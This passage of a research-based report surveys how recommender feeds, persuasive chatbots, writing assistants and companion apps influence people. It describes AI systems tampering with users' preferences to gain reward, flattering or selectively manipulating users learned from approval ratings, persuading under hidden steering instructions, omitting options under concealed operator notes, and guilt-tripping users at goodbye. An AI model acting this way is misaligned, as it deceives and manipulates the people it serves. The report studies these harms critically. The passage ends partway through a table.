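which is true when γ is above about 0.62. An engineer who raises γ from 0.5 to 0.9 to improve long-term engagement would therefore switch this feed from calm posts to provocative ones, perhaps without having thought about provocation at all.

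The system doesn't need a concept of provocation either. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time, so it could find the pattern from the scores alone. The scores don't measure whether the user is better off or would have agreed to the change.

Looking only one step ahead removes the system's incentive to cause the change, but the system can still benefit from it. If a friend sends the user one provocative post, she changes anyway, and a one-step system will then show her provocative posts because 1.5 is more than 1.

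### The causal influence diagram

Researchers find these incentives by drawing a causal influence diagram, which shows what affects what. Squares stand for the system's decisions, circles for facts about the world and diamonds for rewards. Arrows run from causes to effects, or from a piece of information to the decision that uses it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans represent each step of a feed with four variables: the recommendation, the user's real interests, the record of the user's clicks, and the reward, which the system calculates from that record. The system has access to the record but not to the user's real interests.

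The designers want the system to earn reward by showing posts that the user clicks on, and each recorded click earns a point. But a recommendation can also change the user's interests, which changes what she clicks on later and so how much reward the system earns. The system therefore has an "instrumental control incentive" on her interests, meaning that its choices can affect its reward by changing them.

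The path shows only that influencing the user could increase the system's reward. If provocative posts earned 0.9 after the first step instead of 1.5, the arrows would be the same, but the system would gain nothing by changing the user. Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for cases where the system does gain, and they distinguish being able to learn tampering from doing it. A system exploits user tampering if, in at least one situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations didn't affect people's interests. In the example above, provocative posts would then always earn 0.5, and the three-step system would show calm posts. Because it actually shows provocative ones, it is tampering.

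Carroll and colleagues, who include incentives among their four axes of manipulation, warn that it is often unclear which circles and arrows the diagram should have. Whoever draws it must judge, for instance, how to separate a person's beliefs from her preferences.

### Simulations and proposed remedies

Between 2020 and 2022, several groups built simulated users to see whether learning systems would act on such incentives.

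Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked whether one-step systems are as safe as they look. In one test, software played a game against its own past choices. Defecting gained it half a point immediately but lost it a full point in the next round, so a learner that counts only the present reward should always defect. With ordinary training, it nearly always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, the learners often cooperated, giving up immediate reward for later reward. No individual learner aimed at future reward, but selection favoured those whose earlier moves were now earning them more reward.

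Platforms also compare versions of a feed on real users and keep the ones that retain the most people. This resembles the selection step, so it might favour a version that changes its users even if every version optimises only one step ahead.

In a simulated news service, Krueger and colleagues found that population-based training made predictions more accurate and changed users' interests faster and further. It also changed the mix of users. A system can improve its accuracy by driving away people who are hard to predict, and in these runs a single type of user typically came to dominate after a few hundred steps. The proposed remedy, context swapping, rotates learners among separate copies of the environment so that none benefits from its own earlier influence. It worked in small tests but not in the news service.

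Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a system that recommended political news. It showed each user 30 posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing post and a 10% chance for each of the others. Each post from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side. The system learned to use roughly the first quarter of the session to find out which side a user was on. It then showed left-wing users mostly right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half, it showed them left-wing posts, which they had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users and did not try to polarise centrists, since it could not shift them. A much simpler strategy, which chose sources at random for ten steps and then stayed with the most successful one, got a similar number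 of clicks without deliberately polarising anyone. The system still learned the polarising strategy each time the researchers repeated the training.

The most developed remedy comes from Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Before a new recommender is deployed, they use a model trained on past clicks to predict how it would change people's preferences. They then reward the recommender for choosing items that users would also have valued with their original preferences, and with the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations.

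In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a long-run system scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a one-step system. But judged by users' initial preferences, the long-run system's choices scored −0.08, against 1.99 for the one-step system, so users ended up engaged with things that had been worth nothing to them at the start. The penalty raised the long-run system's score on initial preferences to 6.21 and cut its engagement to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but it is almost 30%, which would matter to an advertising business.

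A simpler idea is to keep a fixed model of the user's tastes and reward the system for showing her what that model predicts she would like, regardless of what she clicks on. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that the model goes out of date. Someone who becomes interested in politics for her own reasons would keep getting a feed based on her old tastes.

In all three simulations, the researchers built in the weakness. Krueger and colleagues made interest in a topic rise whenever the system recommended it, Kasirzadeh and Evans made opposing posts polarise users, and Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-run system would act on its incentive. The results are good evidence that learning systems exploit such weaknesses where they exist, but not of how often real people have them.

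Nobody has publicly shown that a deployed feed has learned to do this. YouTube and Meta have both published work on reinforcement learning for recommendation, so the necessary techniques exist, but Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured the extent of manipulative influence in practice. To apply Kasirzadeh and Evans's test, researchers would have to retrain the same system on users it could not influence and compare the two versions, which outsiders can't do.

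### Experiments on real feeds

Field experiments ask an easier question, which is what a ranking does to people, whether or not the system learned it for that purpose.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) describes an experiment that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 Americans during the 2024 election campaign. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to democracy or to the other party, such as support for political violence. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people and added them for others for a week. Each group had its own control group, whose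 feeds the extension did not alter.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their controls, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to about three years' change in American partisan feeling. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anything from 0.15 to 4.06. The final survey came the day after the experiment ended, so the effect may have faded later. Anger and sadness also changed while people were reading, but not in the final survey.

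About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X. Likes, reposts and time on the site did not change significantly, which suggests that a platform could show less hostility without losing much engagement.

In that experiment, the researchers chose the ranking. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking. In summer 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological feed of accounts they followed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter of the users had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

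Switching on the algorithmic feed moved opinions to the right. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. They also gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. Across all the questions on policy and current events, opinions shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other party did not change.

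Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations, and new users of the algorithmic feed began to follow conservative activists. People who left that feed kept following the same accounts, so they kept seeing similar posts.

This may also explain why an earlier large study with Meta found no detectable effect on users' political attitudes when it replaced their algorithmic Facebook and Instagram feeds with chronological ones during the 2020 US election. If an algorithmic feed affects attitudes early, by changing whom people follow, switching it off later would not measurably change them.

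The comparison between on and off is imperfect because people had chosen their original setting themselves. Those who had selected a chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure. The effect seems to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected.

By contrast, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that more partisan video recommendations had no detectable polarising effect in the short term. The researchers ran four experiments with nearly 9,000 people on a site they built to mimic YouTube. They tilted the recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe, in which viewers see only their own side or ever more extreme videos.

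### Do people choose their own feeds?

Sceptics think feeds mostly give people what they were already looking for. Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that viewers often reach extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Researchers had earlier suspected YouTube of leading ordinary viewers to these channels step by step. Manoel Ribeiro, co-author of a 2024 study of YouTube, wrote in a post that people who followed the algorithm at random would probably watch less radical content than they typically do (quoted in Brown, 2024, *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*).

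Other findings support the sceptics. Epstein and colleagues found that the accounts people follow match their values fairly well. When Milli and colleagues ranked tweets by what users said they wanted, the tweets that dropped out were from the other political side. If people want one-sided feeds, an algorithm that supplies them isn't bypassing anyone's judgement.

Critics reply that these experiments are too short. In the YouTube experiments, people watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania, whereas the median participant in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment spent about 19 minutes on X every day. A null result after one sitting rules out a fast effect but is weak evidence about the effects of a year of daily use.

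The critics can't rely on study length alone, because the Meta study measured attitudes up to three months after it began and still found no effect. The X experiment gives them a better reply to sceptics, who treat the decision to follow an account as the user's own, made before the algorithm gets involved. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm changed that decision. Some of what users seem to choose freely in a feed may therefore result from earlier recommendations. How much is unclear, because the experiment covered one platform over one summer and the shift in opinion was small.

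These experiments also don't establish whether heavy users are affected more, though that seems likely. Participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment spent an average of 44 minutes a day on X, more than twice the median, so a minority did much of the scrolling. An average over all participants could hide a large effect on that minority. Gauthier and colleagues expect weaker effects among people who use X only occasionally, but their sample was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

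### Influence without a message

A feed can change people's opinions without manipulating them, since some of its posts may contain good arguments. Franklin and colleagues separate preference change from preference manipulation partly by asking whether people would accept how their preferences came about. That is difficult to ask about a feed, because it puts posts in an order, nearly all of them written by other people, and doesn't address users with claims or advice of its own.

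If a woman lingers on a report of a burglary, her feed may start showing her every burglary within twenty miles. Each report is accurate, but she may come to believe that her street is dangerous when it isn't. The reporters didn't mislead her, and the platform made no claims of its own. The problem is that burglaries take up too much of her feed. Fact-checking, the usual defence against false claims, wouldn't reveal this. She could see it only by comparing her feed with all the posts that the system left out.

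Responsibility is hard to assign for the same reason. The reporters didn't know that one reader would get everything they had written, and the platform, which did know, had written none of it. Laws on platforms have to deal with this split between writing the material and knowing who receives it.

Ranking also influences what people write. If the algorithm shows angry posts to more people, some authors will learn to write angrier ones. Milli and colleagues note that this would change chronological feeds as well. A user who turned the algorithm off would still see posts written to rank well under it.

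## Chatbots and writing assistants that advise

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes a new answer for each person. It can make claims of its own, leave things out and choose a tone, and it can change any of these in its next reply. The person also does more. Pauline can tell the chatbot about her nights and object to what it suggests. If she says that pills have never worked for her, the chatbot can respond to that objection, unlike an advertisement.

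A user can protect herself by asking the chatbot for evidence and refusing to be convinced without it. But each objection also shows the chatbot which argument might work next.

### The DeepMind experiments

In nine experiments published in March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investment and health in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100 and then learned more about the subject. A third of them turned over information cards that favoured one side. The rest talked to Gemini for at least five turns, without knowing that it had instructions to push them towards one option. Under "explicit steering", the researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Under "non-explicit steering", they gave it the same goal but no list of tactics, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent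 facts.

In the policy experiments, participants could then sign a petition and give part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the investment experiments, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one, and could then ask to see a financial adviser or stake a bonus on their choice. In the health experiments, they chose between two supplements for a purpose such as sleep, and could ask for a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial supply. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only afterwards.

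In the table, "moved further" covers people who began neutral or on the favoured side and moved at least halfway from there to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" covers people who began on the other side and crossed the midpoint. The figures in brackets are odds ratios relative to the cards, so 2 means the odds of the outcome were twice as high and 1 means they were the same. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that chance is unlikely to explain.

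| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: moved further | 47% | 55% (1.39)* | 56% (1.46)* |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83)* | 49% (2.10)* |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% (1.25)* | 40% (1.34)* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Investment: moved further | 17% | 42% (3.53)* | 49% (4.76)* |
| Investment: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05)* | 65% (3.44)* |
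| Investment: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Investment: staked bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38)* | 62% (1.52)* |
| Health: moved further | 58% | 50% (0.73)* | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42)* |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: bought trial | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

Gemini changed beliefs more than behaviour, and it was most effective on investment. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that talking helped people engage with the technical details of the funds, which would be as much a benefit of conversation as a danger. The behaviour figures for investment and health don't clearly show that people followed Gemini's advice, because they count anyone who acted on the fund or supplement they had chosen, even if Gemini had argued against it.

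On health, Gemini without the list of tactics did worse than the cards. Participants found it repetitive and not very helpful, perhaps because its safety training made it cautious about medical subjects. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. Unlike the cards in the other experiments, they were written as reviews by other users. Indian participants differed from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a company would learn little about how its chatbot affects Indian patients by testing it only on American investors.

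Many participants don't seem to have noticed that Gemini was taking sides. In the policy experiments, participants rated it 3.7 out of 5 for giving "a balanced and objective perspective" under non-explicit steering, and 3.5 under explicit steering.

### Why more manipulative cues did not mean more success

In the policy experiments, a second language model checked Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. But there was no significant difference between the two conditions in how many people changed their beliefs, signed or donated.

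Part of the explanation is that counting all eight cues together hides differences between them. People were less likely to come to agree with Gemini in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to in those where it blamed another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These correlations don't show causation, however. Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when people were already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it made them slightly more likely to agree.

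The count is also rough. The second model agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set of difficult cases. Errors of that size could hide a real connection between cues and success.

The simplest explanation is that both versions of Gemini also gave people arguments, which may account for most of the effect. Larger experiments on persuasion support this.

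### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. They randomly assigned each conversation one of eight persuasion strategies. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Models told to reframe the issue in terms of the person's moral values did worse than those told only to persuade. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

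Training also made chatbots more persuasive. The researchers trained one model to predict how much a reply would change someone's belief, then had a chatbot draft at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one with the highest prediction. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. Anyone with modest equipment could do the same, and the big companies' safeguards would not apply.

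*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared chatbots with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The chatbots' replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the chatbots to human length and speed, they made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against them.

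These effects shrink with time. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Getting people to act seems to work differently from changing their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), a conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The versions of the chatbot that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures, and supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The gain in signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause.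 Akbulut and colleagues found much smaller effects on petitions, probably in part because they compared Gemini with cards that also argued a case, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared their chatbot with a chat about something unrelated.

Not every study finds an advantage for AI. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that a chatbot running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than a campaign advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds. Most participants were paid to talk to the chatbot. Few voters would choose to spend 15 minutes debating planning law with one, so the effect on elections may be much smaller than the experiments suggest.

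### The cost in accuracy

Fact-checking for the 2025 experiments rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But the settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to concentrate on facts, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinions by 15.9 points and get nearly 30% of its claims wrong.

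Falsehood does not seem to make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more convincing. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on those experiments, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The errors are more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

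Errors can also favour one side. Hause Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates before national elections in the US, Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on this work, reports that the conversations raised support for a candidate by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and that about a third of the effect remained a month later. In all three countries, the chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more false claims, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

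Political opinions are a poor test of whether a chatbot can mislead people, because they often have no agreed right answer. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz instead. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers while a partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, steered them towards a right or wrong answer. When the partner pushed a wrong answer, quiz takers chose it 46% of the time with Claude and 35% with a person. For right answers, the figures were 89% and 85%. Claude, but not the human persuaders, became less persuasive as the quiz went on. People may have learned that their partner was unreliable, which is easier to do in a quiz than in a conversation about pensions.

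### Does knowing the person help?

Many people fear that AI will work out each person's weak points and write messages to match. The evidence conflicts. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found that political advertisements matched to people's personalities worked better than unmatched ones. In the debates reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, the model had an advantage over human opponents when it had basic facts about the person, such as age and political leaning, but no clear advantage without them.

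But *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) found no significant difference in persuasiveness between GPT-4's tailored and generic messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear benefit from tailoring, or from letting people interact with the model. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, including training on it, which together added only 0.43 points.

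That small figure of 0.43 points measures only what a profile adds to a conversation that already responds to the person, so adapting to someone may still make a chatbot more persuasive. Even the chatbots without personal information could read what people wrote and answer it, and in the same experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. No chatbot in these experiments had the information Pauline's might have after a year, such as her sleep, her bereavement and a record of which suggestions she took up, so the results are weak evidence about that case.

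### Is persuading with many facts manipulation?

Thirty-seven claims in a conversation of about 15 minutes is more than two a minute. Hardly anyone could check claims that fast, so this may not be rational persuasion. In the experiments with debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's belief that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they heard was false.

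Whether this amounts to manipulation depends on why the number of claims matters. People may weigh each claim and add it to the others, or a longer list may be more likely to contain the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. Either would be ordinary persuasion. But people may take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing any of them. A chatbot built to exploit that covertly would be manipulative by Susser and colleagues' definition. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations. Giving some participants time and tools to check each claim might, because the effect should shrink in that group if it depends on people not checking.

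Some evidence suggests that the people being persuaded were thinking. Opinions formed without much thought usually fade faster, but the chatbots kept at least as large a share of their effect over time as the human persuaders did. Human persuaders who made more claims were also more successful, and few people would call a debater manipulative for knowing the subject well.

Under Klenk's stricter definition, a system that chooses the reply predicted to change beliefs the most is trying to manipulate, even if all its facts are true. The same may be true of the debating champion.

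A chatbot's hidden instruction to argue for one side seems a stronger ground for complaint than the number of facts it presents. People who know they are talking to an advocate can look for the other side. Many of Gemini's users had no reason to look, because they thought they had already heard both sides.

### Flattery learned from approval

In those experiments, someone gave the chatbot a goal. A chatbot can also learn to influence people without being given one, through training that rewards replies users like. Developers collect ratings of replies, often by asking people which of two they prefer or by recording clicks on a thumbs-up button, and then train the model to produce more replies like the highly rated ones. If people tend to rate agreement above correction, the model learns sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter users even when that makes its replies less accurate. In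 April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was sycophantic, and later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

The same incentive can lead a model to flatter only a few users. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattery 50% of the time. The other two approve of honest answers 30% of the time and flattery 90% of the time. A model that is honest with everyone gets 79% approval on average, and one that flatters everyone gets 50.8%. A model that can tell the two groups apart gets 80.2% by flattering only the two. The gain is small, but training can still reinforce this behaviour. A developer who checked a few dozen conversations at random would probably see only honest answers.

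In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom responded well to harmful encouragement. The models learned to manipulate those users, even when they made up only 2% of the total, and behaved normally with the rest. One model advised a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week. Adding safety training, or using another model to filter out bad conversations, helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how often real chatbots manipulate people.

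*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments that compared flattering and non-flattering models advising people about conflicts with others. Flattery reduced people's willingness to repair the relationship by 28% when they considered a hypothetical conversation and by 10% when they chatted live. People also trusted the flattering model more, rated its answers higher and were more inclined to use it again, so a company that measures satisfaction would count flattery as an improvement. Part of the harm falls on the friend or partner who doesn't get an apology and never saw the conversation.

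Flattery from chatbots may also affect people outside of quarrels. Research summarised in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) found that flattering conversations made people's political attitudes more extreme and more certain. In a technical task, flattery kept people from correcting their own misconceptions.

Flattery is hard to classify under definitions of manipulation based on intention, since perhaps nobody at the company wanted it and the user enjoys it. Klenk's idea of indifference fits it better. A model trained on approval agrees with Pauline about her sister because agreement has earned good ratings, whether or not Pauline is right.

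### Suggestions inside the writer's own text

People who ask a chatbot for advice at least know they are getting it, but a writing assistant that finishes sentences can influence a writer's opinion while the writer is thinking about style.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. They gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue the post and was set up to favour one answer. These participants' posts leaned towards that answer, and so did their responses to an opinion survey afterwards.

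Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later found the same kind of shift on other social issues, in two experiments with 2,582 people. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased. Suggestions shown while people were writing had more effect than similar points read as a fixed text, so exposure to the arguments doesn't fully explain the result. Perhaps people come to believe what they have just written under their own name. Warning participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not remove the effect.

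This influence is also hard for outsiders to see. The writer chose to keep each suggestion that appears in the post. The finished post looks like anyone else's opinion, and fact-checkers have no chatbot reply to examine.

### Answers shaped by advertisers and operators

Researchers introduced the assistant's slant in those experiments, but in a commercial product it could come from whoever pays for the answer or runs the service. OpenAI now shows advertisements to ChatGPT users around the world, and says that advertisers do not influence the chatbot's answers.

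Users would find paid advice much harder to recognise if the payment changed the answer itself. For *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Brian Jay Tang and colleagues built a chatbot that worked personalised product recommendations into its replies and tested it on 179 people. The participants had trouble spotting the advertisements and preferred replies with hidden ones.

Companies can also use chatbot conversations to target advertising elsewhere. In October 2025, Roytburg reported in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, would do this with people's chats with its AI. An expert in the article expected the company to design bots that keep people talking. Longer conversations would then be worth more to Meta, just as longer scrolling is, even if the chatbot never mentioned a product.

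Operators can also shape a chatbot's answers by telling it what to leave out. In October 2026 WIRED reported on instructions that Redact, a company that sells tools for deleting social media posts, had found in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Readers could not see them on the screen. KIberblick's *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen* (2026) quotes one from a page about deleting an account: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." Redact's founder, Dan Saltman (2026), writes in *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* that another told the AI not to cite European data protection law once a user had mentioned a lawyer. WhatsApp said that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot and that a bug, since fixed, had made them appear in the pages.

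Redact found 102 hidden notes on 80 of the 545 help pages, and most were harmless, such as directions to another support channel. WhatsApp's European privacy policy also tells people that they can complain to a regulator, so the company had not hidden the right itself. But someone locked out of an account is more likely to ask the chatbot than to read the policy, and would have no way of knowing that the chatbot had instructions to leave out that option. The chatbot could follow those instructions without saying anything false. The notes show what WhatsApp wanted the chatbot to omit, but not how many people received an incomplete answer.

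### Does it help to know that an AI wrote it?

Labelling AI-written text is a popular remedy, and several laws require some form of it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Isabel Gallegos and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans policy arguments written by an AI. They told some people that an AI expert had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by almost 10 points on average. Nearly everyone believed the labels, but the labels did not significantly change how far opinions moved.

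Knowing about the attempt to persuade doesn't remove the effect either. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbot in Lin and colleagues' US experiment persuaded participants even though they knew it would try to.

Warning labels can change what people think of a flattering chatbot without changing its influence on them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that explicit warnings lowered people's trust in a flattering model and their wish to use it again. But the warnings had little effect on how sure people were that they were in the right, and did not make them more willing to make up with the other person in the dispute. A label might still help over time if it leads people to use such a chatbot less.

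Warning people that a chatbot is biased can reduce its influence more than telling them it is an AI. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and it was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased. This makes sense, because bias is a reason to discount an argument, and people can't judge an argument just from knowing that it came from an AI. But such warnings also lead people to discount honest advice. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so the people who discounted what it said were more likely to keep their mistaken beliefs.

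## Companion apps and care robots

Users of a companion app know without a label that they are talking to an AI, because that is what they signed up for. They come back because they enjoy the companionship, and the relationship can then influence them in ways that a single answer from a chatbot can't.

### How a relationship gives influence

Suppose Pauline talks to a companion app every evening. After a year, the app has a record of her husband's death, her quarrels with her sister and the hours when she can't sleep. To sell her sleeping pills, a stranger would have to guess what might persuade her, but the app can mention her husband. It can also tell her that it missed her today, which may make its next request harder to refuse. The app is available even at three in the morning, when her daughter is asleep and she has nobody else to ask for a second opinion.

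When friends confide in each other, both become vulnerable. Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) point out in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that a robot can use the habits of friendship without being vulnerable itself. In one experiment they cite, a robot persuaded people to disclose intimate information by first telling them "secrets" of its own. Another robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer with a script that matched their cultural background.

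A physical body adds to the effect. In studies that Berzuk and colleagues review, people complied more with a physical robot than with a character on a screen, and felt sorrier for it when it seemed to be in distress. They also reacted more strongly to a robot in the room than to live video of one. This may be because humans evolved to treat anything that moves by itself as alive. A robot's body can also limit people's choices. For example, if a robot can hand over an object but can't take it back, the person is left holding it.

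### What the products do and who uses them

Care robots currently provide more company, reminders and monitoring than physical care. Paro, a furry robot seal used in dementia wards since the 2000s, moves and makes noises when someone strokes it, but doesn't talk. ElliQ, a tabletop robot from Intuition Robotics, starts conversations, remembers earlier ones and reminds its owner to take medicine. South Korean local governments have given a talking doll called Hyodol to thousands of older people who live alone. The doll responds to touch, gives similar reminders and can alert a carer if it detects no movement.

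AI toys put a chatbot inside a teddy bear or a small robot. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested several for its report *Trouble in Toyland*. Some toys acted dismayed when the tester said it was time to leave, and some told the tester where to find matches or knives.

Companion apps have far more users than care robots. In a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, published in November 2026, 33% had used AI as a companion and around 93% had at least one strong friendship in person (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12% in Poland. A survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion, and that most of them found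 it easier to confide in than some of their friends or relatives (Crossmap News, *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion*, 2026).

According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University, 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI. That figure includes people who talk to ChatGPT about personal matters, so most of the 27% may never have installed a companion app.

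### What companion apps say when users leave

Some people say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found farewells in 12% to 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. A goodbye gives the app a chance to change the user's mind before she leaves, which a feed doesn't get when someone stops scrolling.

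The researchers tested six popular apps with 200 conversations on each. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers classified the replies to the goodbye. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which promotes wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

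De Freitas and colleagues argue that app companies have a motive for this because they earn more when people stay. But the motive doesn't predict the figures very well. Chai carried advertising and had the lowest rate of the five, while Replika carried none and had more than twice Chai's rate. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and some users may enjoy a possessive character. The audit therefore shows how the apps behave, but not whether anyone designed them to do so.

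To measure the effect on people, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie replied either neutrally or with one of five tactics from the audit. Participants could leave at once or carry on for up to ten minutes. The shares in the table add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Average messages they sent |
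|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A wish for a peaceful day | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
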